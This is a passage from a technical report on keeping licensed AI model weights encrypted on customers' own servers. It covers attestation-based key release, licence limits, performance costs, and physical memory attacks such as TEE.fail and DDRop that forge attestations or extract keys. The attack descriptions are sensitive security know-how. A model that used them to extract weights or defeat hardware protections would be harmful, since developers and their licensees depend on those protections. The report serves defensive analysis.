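Rohlf accepted that the iPhone's security chip had largely held up, but thought it a poor comparison because someone trying to evade export controls would invest far more than someone trying to install unauthorised apps. The data-centre example is an even weaker comparison, because Google owns the chips it checks and has no reason to cheat its own checks.

CNAS had already conceded part of this, writing in its report that commercial versions were not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. As an early step, it proposed chips that would show permanent signs of tampering, which inspectors could look for. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) repeated the phone and data-centre examples but said that existing mechanisms must be "significantly hardened". Both sides therefore agreed that current chips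 were not good enough. The iPhone and Google's data centres show that companies can use these mechanisms on a large scale, but they are poor evidence of how well the mechanisms would resist a hostile owner.

Rohlf's test works differently for locked weights. If defeating the protection costs $10,000 per chip, someone who needs 10,000 unlicensed chips would have to spend $100 million. But someone who wants a model's weights needs to break into only one server that holds them, so giving every chip its own key is a much weaker defence for weights. Rohlf also objects that chip licensing fails if buyers can get equally powerful chips without the controls. This matters less for weights, because an AI developer can refuse to send its key to those chips.

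The likely attacker is different too. CNAS distinguished between attackers who would spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery, those who would spend heavily but still hide it, and those who would spend heavily and not care who knew. A smuggler's customer abroad may be beyond the reach of the law, whereas a bank that licenses an AI model has a contract and a reputation to lose, and might agree to let the developer inspect its servers for signs of tampering.

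## 2025 to 2026: encrypted weights on the customer's premises

Several companies now offer AI models that arrive encrypted and run on the customer's own servers. They document in some detail how this works, but there is little public information about how many customers use it.

### What is on sale

Google announced that it would offer its Gemini models in customers' own data centres through its Google Distributed Cloud product, on servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. According to IT-Online, confidential computing would protect the Gemini models as well as the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data.

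NVIDIA says two other on-premises arrangements already use its technology. One, from Dell and SpaceXAI, runs on Blackwell chips. In the other, the speech-model developer Deepgram works with the encryption company Fortanix to keep its weights and its customers' recordings encrypted while the model runs. Fortanix also sells the key-release software to other developers. In October 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on Fortanix's joint platform with NVIDIA, and in March 2026 Fortanix (2026) promoted a product for proprietary models in companies' own data centres.

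NVIDIA's design for running encrypted models in containers, a common way of packaging server software, is generally available, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. A newer option, Confidential Bare Metal, dates from 21 October 2026, as reported in Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It gives the AI developer a whole server in a cloud company's or customer's building, and the developer operates and checks the software itself. The customer's administrators no longer run the machine day to day, but they still have physical access to it.

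NVIDIA's success stories name the suppliers but not the banks or hospitals that run the models, and they give no sales figures. Google's announcement is evidence that Google wants to sell Gemini this way, not that many customers have bought it. The technology is available, but nobody outside these companies can tell whether it protects a handful of installations or thousands.

### How NVIDIA's architecture releases a model

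NVIDIA's reference architecture divides responsibility among several parties. The table is based on NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*. A bank with its own server room would usually be both the data owner and the platform operator.

| Party | What it controls | What it must not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the software that runs them and the list of approved versions | The customer's data stores and logs |
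| Data owner | Who may use the model, what data goes in and what the system logs | Readable weights or their key |
| Platform operator | The servers, firmware, storage and network | Readable weights, their key or the contents of protected memory |
| Key-release authority | The checks that a machine must pass to get the key | Administrative control of the servers |

If the bank licenses a model, the delivery goes roughly as follows, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.

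1. **The developer prepares the package.** It signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights and writes a policy stating when the key may be released.
2. **The parties record what a correct machine looks like.** They register measurements, which are digital fingerprints of the approved software, firmware and GPU settings.
3. **The bank starts a confidential virtual machine.** Its staff choose the server and launch the developer's package, but cannot look inside once it is running.
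4. **The machine asks for the key.** A verifier sends it a random number that has never been used before. The machine returns attestations covering the processor, the GPU and the software, all tied to that number, so nobody can reuse a recording of an earlier reply.
5. **The key broker decides.** It compares the evidence with the registered measurements. It refuses if, for example, the firmware is unexpected, a security feature is off or the issuer has revoked a certificate.
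6. **The broker sends the key.** The key travels over an encrypted channel that ends inside the virtual machine.
7. **The software decrypts the weights in protected memory.** It then begins to answer requests from the bank's applications.

The sequence resembles the one for renting a 4K film, except that the server checks the software much more closely. The key broker receives a fresh measurement of the program that will handle the weights, whereas a film service mostly relies on a certificate as evidence that the player's maker followed the rules.

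Much of the protection depends on who runs the key broker. In the version for ordinary virtual machines, described in *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer loads the keys and the release policy into a key manager on the customer's premises. If the customer's staff could edit that policy, they could approve a program that writes the weights to disk, and every later check would pass. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* therefore gives the developer control of the key policy, while the customer controls the infrastructure. NVIDIA's threat model does not cover attacks by a dishonest or compromised administrator of the key-release service.

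The developer also gains some control over the bank's maintenance. A new driver or firmware version changes the measurements, so the broker stops releasing the key until someone has reviewed and registered the new version. The bank's staff can restart, move or delete the software in an emergency, but NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* gives them no emergency access to the key. The review requirement could help the developer enforce security updates more strictly than CyberLink did for PowerDVD, but it could also leave the bank without its model while it waits for the developer to approve an urgent fix.

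NVIDIA and Fortanix validated one version of the design on a Dell server with AMD processors and eight Blackwell GPUs, and disabled remote login to the virtual machine. Together, the GPUs had about 760 GiB of memory, which would fit roughly 816 billion weights at one byte each but leave no room for the model's working data. A model with more than a trillion weights would need heavier compression or more servers. NVIDIA's *Sizing and Performance* rules out spreading a model over several servers on platforms that do not support confidential computing between them. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system extends the protected area to a whole rack with 72 GPUs, which should ease this limit for customers who buy one.

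### What the architecture leaves out

NVIDIA's protections are aimed at people with administrative control of the software. They should stop an administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory, copying readable weights from storage, or attaching a debugging tool. NVIDIA lists several things that they do not stop:

- flaws in the approved software, including any that would let a user extract the weights
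- side channels
- physical attacks on the machine
- an operator who simply switches the service off

The architecture's limitations page covers container software and server settings, and links to a longer list. That list includes practical requirements, such as putting every GPU in the server in confidential mode and assigning all the GPUs a model uses to one virtual machine. But NVIDIA also states in the same documentation that most physical attacks are out of scope and that the servers "should be in physically secure datacenters".

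However good the security is on a customer's premises, the guards work for the customer. NVIDIA nevertheless says that the design lets developers put expensive proprietary models in customers' data centres without exposing them to the customers' "infrastructure administrators". Both can be true if the developer fears a rogue administrator working from a keyboard but trusts the customer, as a company, not to open the server's case. If the developer does not trust the company, the most important attack is a physical one, which NVIDIA's own terms exclude from the design's protection.

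Other vendors make similar exceptions. The *Security Model* for an encrypted service from Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, lists side channels and attacks requiring deep physical access among the remaining risks.

The customer also takes a risk, because it runs another company's program, which it cannot inspect, next to its most sensitive records. NVIDIA's architecture does not protect against a malicious package from the model provider. The bank can limit the damage by controlling which network addresses the virtual machine may contact. NVIDIA suggests that customers with regulated data may still want an outside audit or a review of the source code. Such an audit would also help the developer, since a mistake in the approved software could expose the weights.

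### The Weight Custody Manifest

Every developer that ships encrypted weights has to write release conditions and get somebody to apply them. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open format for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique as saying that the format "protects the model from the customer", and that existing products do the reverse. NVIDIA had published its own architecture for withholding weights from customers by June, so Siddique's claim overstates the format's novelty. OPAQUE's contribution is a common format for the conditions and a more explicit way to withdraw permission.

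The manifest is a file that identifies one set of weights. It lists the approved software measurements and the hardware evidence that a machine must supply. The builder, which made the model, and the custodian, which runs the key-release service, both sign it. Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the key broker must keep its own record of which manifest it accepts. Otherwise a customer could write a more permissive one, sign it with its own keys and present it as genuine.

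When a machine requests the model's key, the broker issues a single-use challenge, similar to the random number in NVIDIA's architecture. The machine also creates a temporary pair of encryption keys and includes the public one in its attestation. The broker encrypts the model's key so that only the matching private key can decrypt it. If a customer used an unapproved machine to forward an approved machine's attestation, the unapproved machine couldn't decrypt the reply, because the private key would still be inside the approved one.

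The format also requires the machine to renew its permission at intervals that the parties choose. If the permission lapses, the software must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Without these renewals or other checks after startup, a customer that never restarted its server might keep using the model for months after the developer had disabled the key. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event when the machine starts. In one test in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the developer disables a key, and the model is expected to fail to decrypt at startup.

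Renewal works only if the approved software erases what it holds. Siddique warns that a program can change its recorded status without clearing the memory. Erasing the key alone would not be enough in practice, because the GPU would still contain the decrypted weights.

OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and separately on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are useful evidence that the exchange works with real attestations. They did not test whether it withstands a hostile owner, because nobody was trying to break into the machines, and the AMD and Intel servers were in buildings that Microsoft or Google guarded.

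The software passes all 91 checks in its public test suite, but the checks use synthetic evidence, with made-up certificate authorities in place of the chip makers' real ones, and they do not verify a GPU's signatures at all. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together as one ordinary Python program and releases a placeholder instead of a real key. In Siddique's trial, the broker released the placeholder to software with an approved measurement and refused it to software with a different one. The tests are a reasonable way to find mistakes in the broker's logic, and other companies could use them to check their own versions, but they do not show whether a particular server can keep a key secret.

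Pogorelec points out that one cannot tell from a valid signature whether the chip made it or an attacker made it with a key extracted from the chip. Better software cannot remove this limit. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and refers readers to the published research on physical attacks.

### Which limits the machinery can enforce

**Approved machines and software.** Attestation lets a developer restrict a model to one type of server, or to particular chips if the policy includes their identities. NVIDIA's acceptance tests require the system to refuse the key if someone has altered the software package or the GPU is not in confidential mode. However, a program that can export the weights will still pass attestation if the developer has approved it, because attestation does not check whether approved software is safe.

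**Fine-tuning.** A developer can permit fine-tuning under supervision by approving a program that trains the model inside the TEE and encrypts the result. Google's plan to protect Gemini customers' fine-tuning data suggests there is demand for this. Deciding what the customer may train the model to do is difficult, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals and the developer normally cannot see the training data.

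**Expiry.** The developer's server can enforce an end date by checking its own clock and refusing to renew permission after that date. The customer's machine must still detect when its last permission has expired. It cannot rely on the clock of the operating system outside the TEE, because the customer controls that clock. A timer inside the processor could measure the hours since the last renewal, but after a shutdown the machine would need another source for the date. Siddique likewise tells companies to connect the renewal mechanism to a suitable time source.

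**Quotas.** The approved software can easily count the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's output, because it produces all of them, but protecting the saved count from the customer is harder. If the software saves the total to an encrypted file on the customer's disk, the customer cannot edit the file but can copy the whole disk at the start of the month and restore it at the end. Encryption does not prevent this, because the old file is genuine. Fortanix says that its product ties stored secrets to a particular machine and software version, which should stop a copied disk from working in a different machine. That alone does not stop the customer from restoring an old copy on the same machine. Preventing that requires either a hardware counter that can only go up or a server elsewhere that stores the last value.

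**Territory.** NVIDIA's key-release sequence does not check where the machine is. A developer could approve only chips that it knows were delivered to Germany, for example, but the customer could later move the server. The timing method that O'Gara and colleagues describe would help only if the machine had a network connection.

To limit the purposes a model is used for, the developer can include a second, smaller model that checks each request and blocks those that seem to be for a forbidden purpose. This filter is part of the approved software, so a customer cannot remove it without losing the key that decrypts the weights. But the filter can still be wrong, because it receives only the text of the request, which may not reveal who is asking or why.

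The developer is also unlikely to see patterns of misuse. The developer decides which events its software reports, but the platform operator decides whether to collect them, so a customer could withhold reports of its own misuse. The approved software could refuse to continue until the developer confirmed receipt of a report, though this would require a connection and the customer's consent. The software could also lock itself after blocking too many requests. That lock would need the same protection as a quota, or the customer could undo it by restoring the disk to its state before the violations.

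### A 90-day licence on an offline server

A hospital might want to use a model for 90 days on a server with no internet connection, and a developer might agree to supply up to 9 billion tokens. That averages 100 million tokens a day, or about 1,160 a second. The design below is hypothetical. NVIDIA's documentation describes an on-site key manager, but the developer would add the licence's clock and token counter.

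The first task is to attest the server without contacting anyone. By default, NVIDIA's setup sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's online service. Intel describes a local verifier as an alternative, and NVIDIA advises offline sites to store the GPU's reference data in advance. The verifier must run where the hospital's staff cannot alter it, for example in a separate TEE or a hardware security module. If it ran on an ordinary computer, the staff could modify it to approve anything.

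Suppose the developer supplies a hardware security module containing the model's key, a battery-powered clock and a counter. The clock doesn't need to be very accurate, since an error of 20 parts per million would put it less than three minutes out after 90 days. But the hospital must not be able to set it back. When the server requests the time from the module, it includes a fresh random number so that nobody can replay an earlier response.

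It is more practical for the module to issue tokens in blocks of one million than to count them individually, because updating its permanent memory more than a thousand times a second would wear the memory out. Before the model produces any output, the server requests a block, and the module adds one to its counter and signs a permission. The full quota is 9,000 blocks, so at the average rate the server would request one about every 14 minutes. If the server crashed, the hospital would lose whatever remained of the current block, at most about 0.01 per cent of its quota.

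This also deals with restored disks. If the hospital used 8,000 blocks and then restored the server's disk from a first-day copy, the file on the disk would show no use, but the module would still have only 1,000 blocks left. Two copies of the virtual machine would use the same counter. The licence would have to require this exchange with the module after every restart, so that a restored machine could not reuse a block.

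On day 90 the module stops issuing blocks and releasing the key. The approved software then has to finish, wipe the key and clear the weights. After the deadline, a server could produce at most the rest of its last block, and the developer could prevent even this by giving each block a short time limit.

Revocation is much weaker offline than online. If researchers find a serious flaw on day 20, the developer cannot stop the module remotely. NVIDIA's terms require companies that store its attestation results for a product to tell users promptly about any revocation, but someone has to bring that information to an isolated server. The developer could make the stored security data expire every 30 days, so the hospital would have to bring in a new signed file on days 30 and 60. A flawed machine might then keep running the model for up to 30 days after a revocation, instead of until the licence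 ends. The hospital would risk losing access to the model if the file arrived late.

The clock and the counter are probably easier to protect physically, because companies already make sealed modules for banks. But the weights have to run on a GPU server that lacks that protection. Anyone who extracted them from the server, or obtained the key with a forged attestation, could run the model with no end date or quota. The setup in the example can therefore enforce a commercial limit on a customer that leaves the server's hardware alone, but not on one that breaks the server's TEE, however strong the module is. Because the setup is offline, nobody outside the hospital would see the warning signs.

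### The cost in speed

Confidential mode hardly affects the GPU's calculations, but it slows the traffic between chips, so the overall slowdown depends on how often the software moves data or sends a command. The table compares NVIDIA's own measurements with two tests independent of NVIDIA. One is by Asad and Grunseid. The other, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), reports tests of Blackwell servers for Tinfoil, which runs AI models for customers inside TEEs. Both independent tests come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing.

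| Test | Software | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, eight-GPU Blackwell system | Adapted to confidential mode | 1.0 to 7.5% lower output |
| Asad and Grunseid, Blackwell | Adapted | About 1 to 3% lower output |
| Verma and Drean, Blackwell | Adapted | As little as 1% more delay between tokens |
| Asad and Grunseid, Blackwell | Standard | 30 to 40% penalty |
| Verma and Drean, Blackwell | Standard | About 30% to over 100% more delay between tokens |
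| Asad and Grunseid, training on Blackwell | Well configured | 10 to 13% slower |
| Verma and Drean, training on Blackwell | NVIDIA's training software | 21 to 30% lower output |

NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance. In its published table, only 2 of the 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests lost 2 per cent or less. The others lost up to 7.5 per cent, with the largest losses for short prompts and many simultaneous requests. These losses are still modest, and in all three sets of results well-adapted software lost little performance.

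The large penalties come from waiting for data transfers. After each token, the GPU sends the result to the main processor, which normally prepares the next step while the transfer finishes. In confidential mode, the scheduling program may have to wait for the transfer, which leaves the GPU idle. Adapted software has a separate process wait instead. Verma and Drean found the worst delays when few people were using the model, because there was less other work to fill the gaps. A bank department with a dozen users could easily face these delays.

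A model can run in confidential mode without code changes, as NVIDIA says, but Verma and Drean note that getting good performance often takes changes to the software. On a customer's premises, the developer has to make those changes, since the customer cannot alter the approved package. Asad and Grunseid add that NVIDIA's detailed performance-tracing tools turn off automatically in confidential mode so that they don't leak protected data. A customer with a slow model would thus have fewer ways to find the cause.

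The training results differ more. Verma and Drean trained a published 70-billion-weight model, while Asad and Grunseid used in-house models and different software, so the figures are not directly comparable. Verma and Drean also found that fine-tuning methods that change only a small part of the model lost proportionally more speed than full training. Each step does less calculation but needs much of the same communication. This is a disadvantage for on-premises customers, who are more likely to want a small adjustment than a full training run.

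Loading the weights is also slower in confidential mode. Verma and Drean measured the usual fast method of copying data to a Blackwell GPU at 55.7 gigabytes a second normally and 4 to 11 in confidential mode. Copying a terabyte over one link would take 18 seconds normally and about 1.5 to 4 minutes in confidential mode. An alternative method reached 15 gigabytes a second, which would reduce the time to just over a minute. If a developer required a nightly restart so that the server had to request its key again, copying the weights would add only a few minutes a day.

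## Since 2025: what physical access does to confidential computing

NVIDIA leaves physical security to whoever runs the building. In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used physical access to get past the TEEs in server processors. All three relied on cheap equipment connected between the processor and its memory. Some of the Battering RAM team helped produce a fourth attack, DDRop, in September 2026.

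All four attacks require physical access to the server. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the operating system. A customer that runs a model on its own premises has both.

### Four cheap attacks

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV servers with DDR4 memory | Protected data |
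| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX servers with DDR4 memory | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys and secrets from protected software |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR5 memory | Protected data and forged TDX attestations |

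Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. A developer could have avoided both attacks by requiring servers with DDR5, a newer type of memory, but TEE.fail, a later attack from the group behind WireTap, also works on DDR5 servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues say in *TEE.fail* that the attack affects nearly all the server TEEs then on the market.

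Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, so it was easy to dismiss physical attacks as something for well-funded laboratories. Chuang and colleagues say that a hobbyist could do the work with second-hand equipment. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts worth $159, about a thousandth of the older figure, though this leaves out labour and development and assumes that the buyer makes ten devices at once. Even the individual professional on RAND's scale of attackers could easily afford that. An attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and can do everything else through software.

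DDRop was also the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, meaning the attacker could alter protected data as well as read it, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The researchers could read another virtual machine's memory only in TDX's default mode, but they could forge an attestation for their own virtual machine even in the stricter mode.

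In 2025, Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel servers. On AMD servers, they extracted a signing key that belonged to software inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a recent AMD feature meant to hide even the encrypted data from the hypervisor. They also took the master key of Secret Network, the blockchain that the SGX.Fail team had broken into earlier, directly from an enclave without forging anything. Protecting attestation keys better would therefore not be enough, because the key to an AI model also has to be inside the virtual machine once the broker has sent it.

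None of the four teams reported taking a commercial model's weights. They attacked the main processor's memory, not the memory sealed inside a GPU's package. But the weights and their key pass through the main processor's virtual machine on the way to the GPU, so a developer cannot rely on the GPU's protection alone.

### A valid signature from a stolen key

For AI developers, the most important result of TEE.fail is that Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running AI software with no TEE protection. They passed off a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, so they did not have to break into a GPU. The verifier accepted it because the verifier relied on the main processor's attestation, which they could forge. They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software under Intel TDX. One was a front end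 for a language model.

This undermines key release. A key broker checks that a trusted key signed the attestation and that the measurements match the approved software. Someone who has stolen the signing key can write the expected measurements and sign them, and both checks will pass. The random number in NVIDIA's design and the temporary keys in OPAQUE's manifest prevent a customer from reusing or forwarding a genuine attestation, but they don't prevent someone with the stolen key from signing a new one.

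One compromised server can leak a model licensed to many customers, even if every other customer's TEEs work. Suppose a developer licenses the same encrypted model to 40 banks, and 39 of them guard their servers perfectly. An employee of the fortieth extracts its server's attestation key and uses it to request the model's decryption key. The broker sends the decryption key, and the employee decrypts the weights on an ordinary computer.

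CyberLink could have refused the PC in the SGX.Fail study because the PC's attestation showed it was out of date. The Intel servers in the TEE.fail study had every security update and full trusted status, so a stricter policy on updates would not have excluded them. The developer would have to learn of the theft some other way before it could revoke the server.

A broker might also send a secret to the wrong machine because of a weakness in the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. A client could verify a legitimate server and then unknowingly encrypt its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented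 this.

Sakurai (2026) is less pessimistic in *TEE Anchor*, arguing that the better designs fail only if a private key leaks from the TEE, which Sakurai assumes would require a physical attack. If so, a developer could largely solve the problem for servers in guarded buildings, but not for a server whose owner is the attacker.

In March 2026 a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies reported extracting an SGX root key from an Intel Gemini Lake consumer chip. Intel (2026) said the problem affected only that chip family and not TDX, so the finding does not show that the root keys of current Intel servers are exposed. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older Milan server processors.

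### Why Intel and AMD call these attacks out of scope

The researchers told Intel about TEE.fail in April 2025, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Intel and AMD published replies on 28 October. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists affected processors from fourth-generation Xeon server chips to Xeon 6. Intel maintains that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and AMD gave the same reason for not planning any mitigations. The companies had responded similarly to the two earlier attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

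The companies also have a practical reason for not fixing the problem. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. SGX on PCs had used stronger encryption, but for at most 512 MB of memory. Intel chose weaker encryption for servers so that SGX could protect up to a terabyte. A full repair would need new chips that provide the stronger encryption for that much memory, and as of 2026 Sakurai thought it unrealistic to wait for them.

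AMD has been more willing to act when a firmware update could help. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD announced fixes in December 2025 for a different physical attack, though it considered that attack out of scope too. AMD's newer firmware also checks for one kind of memory tampering when a server starts and includes the result in the attestation.

Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is reasonable for a public cloud. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that the design trusts the cloud company to host the hardware but not to run the hypervisor. One company usually does both jobs, but the distinction makes sense because a hacker on another continent might take over a hypervisor, while a memory attack requires somebody to enter a guarded building, find the right server and open it. A cloud company would also risk losing its other customers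 if it attacked one of them. Asad and colleagues therefore think the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out.

Soon after TEE.fail, Schneier (2025) took the opposite view in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Vendors do advertise TEEs as protection from the cloud provider, and a provider employs people who can open servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues name technicians and contractors as possible attackers. Someone could also tamper with a server during delivery, or a government could compel a provider to give it access. Customers could therefore easily misunderstand what they are buying. Still, a cloud customer that understands the limits of this protection can choose a provider it trusts to guard the building.

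An AI developer can't make that choice when the customer owns the building. The bank then runs the hypervisor and hosts the hardware, and it is also the party the developer wants to keep away from the weights. It could leave a server open on a workbench for a month, or buy an identical one to practise attacks on. KU Leuven says an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

Most banks would probably never try this, but if one were willing to open the server, the developer's main protection would be the contract.

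### Keys for known machines

The quickest defence to adopt is for the broker to release keys only to particular processors. Chuang and colleagues suggest approving processors known to be in secure places. After they disclosed TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began checking the location of their machines or approving individual processors.

Every current server TEE gives its processor a unique identity number. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that runs a group of servers signs a certificate for each server's number. The broker first checks the ordinary attestation, then checks that the number in it matches one of these certificates. A thief cannot use a stolen attestation key to impersonate one of the organisation's other servers, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel systems. The table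 draws on Sakurai's comparison with other schemes.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | Intended only for cloud providers using AMD processors |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Covers only Intel's SGX and TDX |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of independent organisations | Needs costly checks, such as visits by members, and a majority vote |
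| TEE Anchor | The organisation that runs the machine | Depends on that organisation's physical security |

These schemes would stop a stranger who has broken into a server in a workshop from passing it off as a bank's. Only customers the developer has approved could then attempt the attack, rather than anyone who can buy a suitable server. The developer would also know which customer's server requests the key, and could withdraw approval without waiting for the chip maker.

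But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own servers. That exception is minor for a cloud, but when a model runs on a customer's premises, the main suspect is the customer, who can reach the server. If one of the approved banks opens its own server to tamper with it, the attestation will still contain the correct identity number, so checking that number won't reveal the attack.

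### Guarding or sealing the server

A developer could have its own staff control access to the hardware, for example by renting a locked cage in the customer's data centre, installing cameras and allowing nobody in without an escort. This would restore the separation that cloud TEEs rely on, between whoever guards the hardware and whoever might attack it. NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal restores it only partly, because the customer still has physical access.

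Permanent guards would make sense for a large installation but not for a hospital with a single server. The developer could send inspectors there instead, but an attack may take very little time. If inspectors make unannounced visits at random, once every 90 days on average, the chance that they find a device left in the server for one day is 1 − e^(−1/90), or about 1 per cent. The inspectors therefore need something that shows, weeks later, that somebody opened the case.

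Tamper-evident seals can show when someone has tampered with a machine. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that evidence of tampering is a more suitable standard for governing AI chips than absolute tamper-proofing. Ansari draws a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, which does not need to make it impossible for a country to divert nuclear material if it can reliably detect the diversion.

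This approach works by deterrence, so it depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. If a company could gain $20 million from a stolen model and the seals gave the developer a 50 per cent chance of detecting the theft, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million to make stealing unprofitable on average. The threat of a penalty might well deter a bank with assets and a licence to lose, but probably not a state intelligence service or a company that plans to disappear.

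Late detection is also less useful for model weights than for chips. An inspector who finds an altered chip can have it removed to prevent further misuse, but a broken seal on a server may only help identify the culprit, since the stolen weights cannot be recovered. Seals therefore suit a developer that mainly wants to protect its income, while one worried about a dangerous model needs something that prevents the first theft.

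### Enclosures that respond to tampering

An enclosure like the one around IBM's 4758 security module could stop the theft by erasing the model's key and the decrypted weights when someone tried to open it. A false alarm would do less harm than in a bank's module, because the developer could inspect the server and then release the key again. But an offline customer would have to wait for someone to bring the key.

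Nobody appears to sell an AI server with this kind of protection. The 4758 was a small device, while an AI server produces a lot of heat and technicians sometimes need to replace its parts. The enclosure would have to let out the heat without giving an attacker a way in, and each repair would require shutting down the model and resealing the case.

Ansari reviews a proposal called FlexHEG, which puts a supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor the instructions and data going to and from an AI chip. Its designers want to enforce limits on computation rather than protect weights, but they face much the same engineering problem. Ansari notes that a single enclosure is easier to harden than security circuits spread across a chip, but creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the monitoring would slow the chip.

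Ansari rates such computation meters as needing more research and cites a judgement that no working prototypes exist. By another estimate in the review, it would take four more years after development is finished for enough chips to have the feature. An enclosure that only protected weights might be ready sooner because it wouldn't need the meter. In the meantime, developers can combine approved processors with seals and inspections, which mostly restrain customers with something to lose.

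### Locks that tie a model to hardware

Because the hardware may fail, some researchers have tried to build locks into the weights. They have tested most of these locks on small models, and they differ in what they assume the thief has.

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues consider a thief who has a model's weights and knows its architecture but has no authorised hardware. They propose soft locks, which make the model less accurate or slower on unauthorised hardware, and hard locks, which make the weights unusable without an authorised chip.

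To make a soft lock, the developer trains the model to work well in one configuration and badly in another. Chips differ in the number formats they handle efficiently, so a model might be trained to be accurate with 32-bit numbers and inaccurate with 8-bit ones. In one test, a small image-recognition model was right 90 per cent of the time in the authorised format and about 25 per cent of the time in the other. With a different pair of formats the lock mostly failed, because accuracy fell to 47 per cent even in the authorised format and was only about six percentage points lower in the other.

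A soft lock stays in the weights when somebody copies them, so it can still give limited help after a leak. A thief can make other hardware imitate the authorised configuration. Doing so reduced the output of OPT, a language model, by about 47 per cent. That would inconvenience a thief and make a large service more expensive to run, but the model would still work. Retraining took roughly as much computation as the original training and did not always restore the model's performance. Adding random noise to the weights weakened the lock in some tests.

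A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key calculated from a physical peculiarity of the chip. Clifford and colleagues tried using the time a GPU takes for a series of operations, but this gave fewer than 20 bits of randomness, or at most about a million possible keys. They measured about 1.3 seconds per guess for a small model, so a thief could try every key within 16 days. The state of a chip's memory at startup gave more than 256 bits, too many to guess, but using it would require firmware support that does not yet exist.

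Even a perfect hard lock protects only the scrambled file. The authorised chip has to unscramble the weights to run the model, and anyone who copies the unscrambled weights has a model without the lock. Clifford and colleagues also assume that the thief has no authorised hardware, but a paying customer has some in its server room. Hard locks therefore protect against much the same thieves as encryption with a key that never leaves the chip.

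### Removing part of the model

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* uses part of the model as the key. The developer picks a small set of influential weights, replaces them with zeros in the distributed file and keeps the real values in a TEE. An authorised machine puts them back. The developer can also confine fine-tuning to these weights, so an update does not require a new copy of the whole model or accidentally undo the lock.

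In a test with 100 categories of image, a model without its missing weights was right 1.02 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. With older locks, accuracy was still as high as 87 per cent after an update. The researchers tested three image models and three language models, including BERT, all tiny compared with the models a bank might license today. They assume that the thief can examine every weight in the locked copy and try to repair it by further training, but has only limited suitable data.

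The lock would help if somebody leaked the main file without the missing weights, as might happen if a customer kept a readable copy of the locked model on an ordinary disk. But the complete model has to exist somewhere while it is running, and the researchers exclude attacks that break the TEE or take keys from the hardware. The lock relies on the same TEE that the memory attacks defeat, so it does not protect the model from a customer who opens the server.

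### Asking permission for each answer

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious goal. Users would have a complete copy of a model but still need the owner's permission for each answer. To get permission, a user would send the owner a coded form of the request and receive a digital token that works only for that request. Without a valid token, the model would give poor answers.

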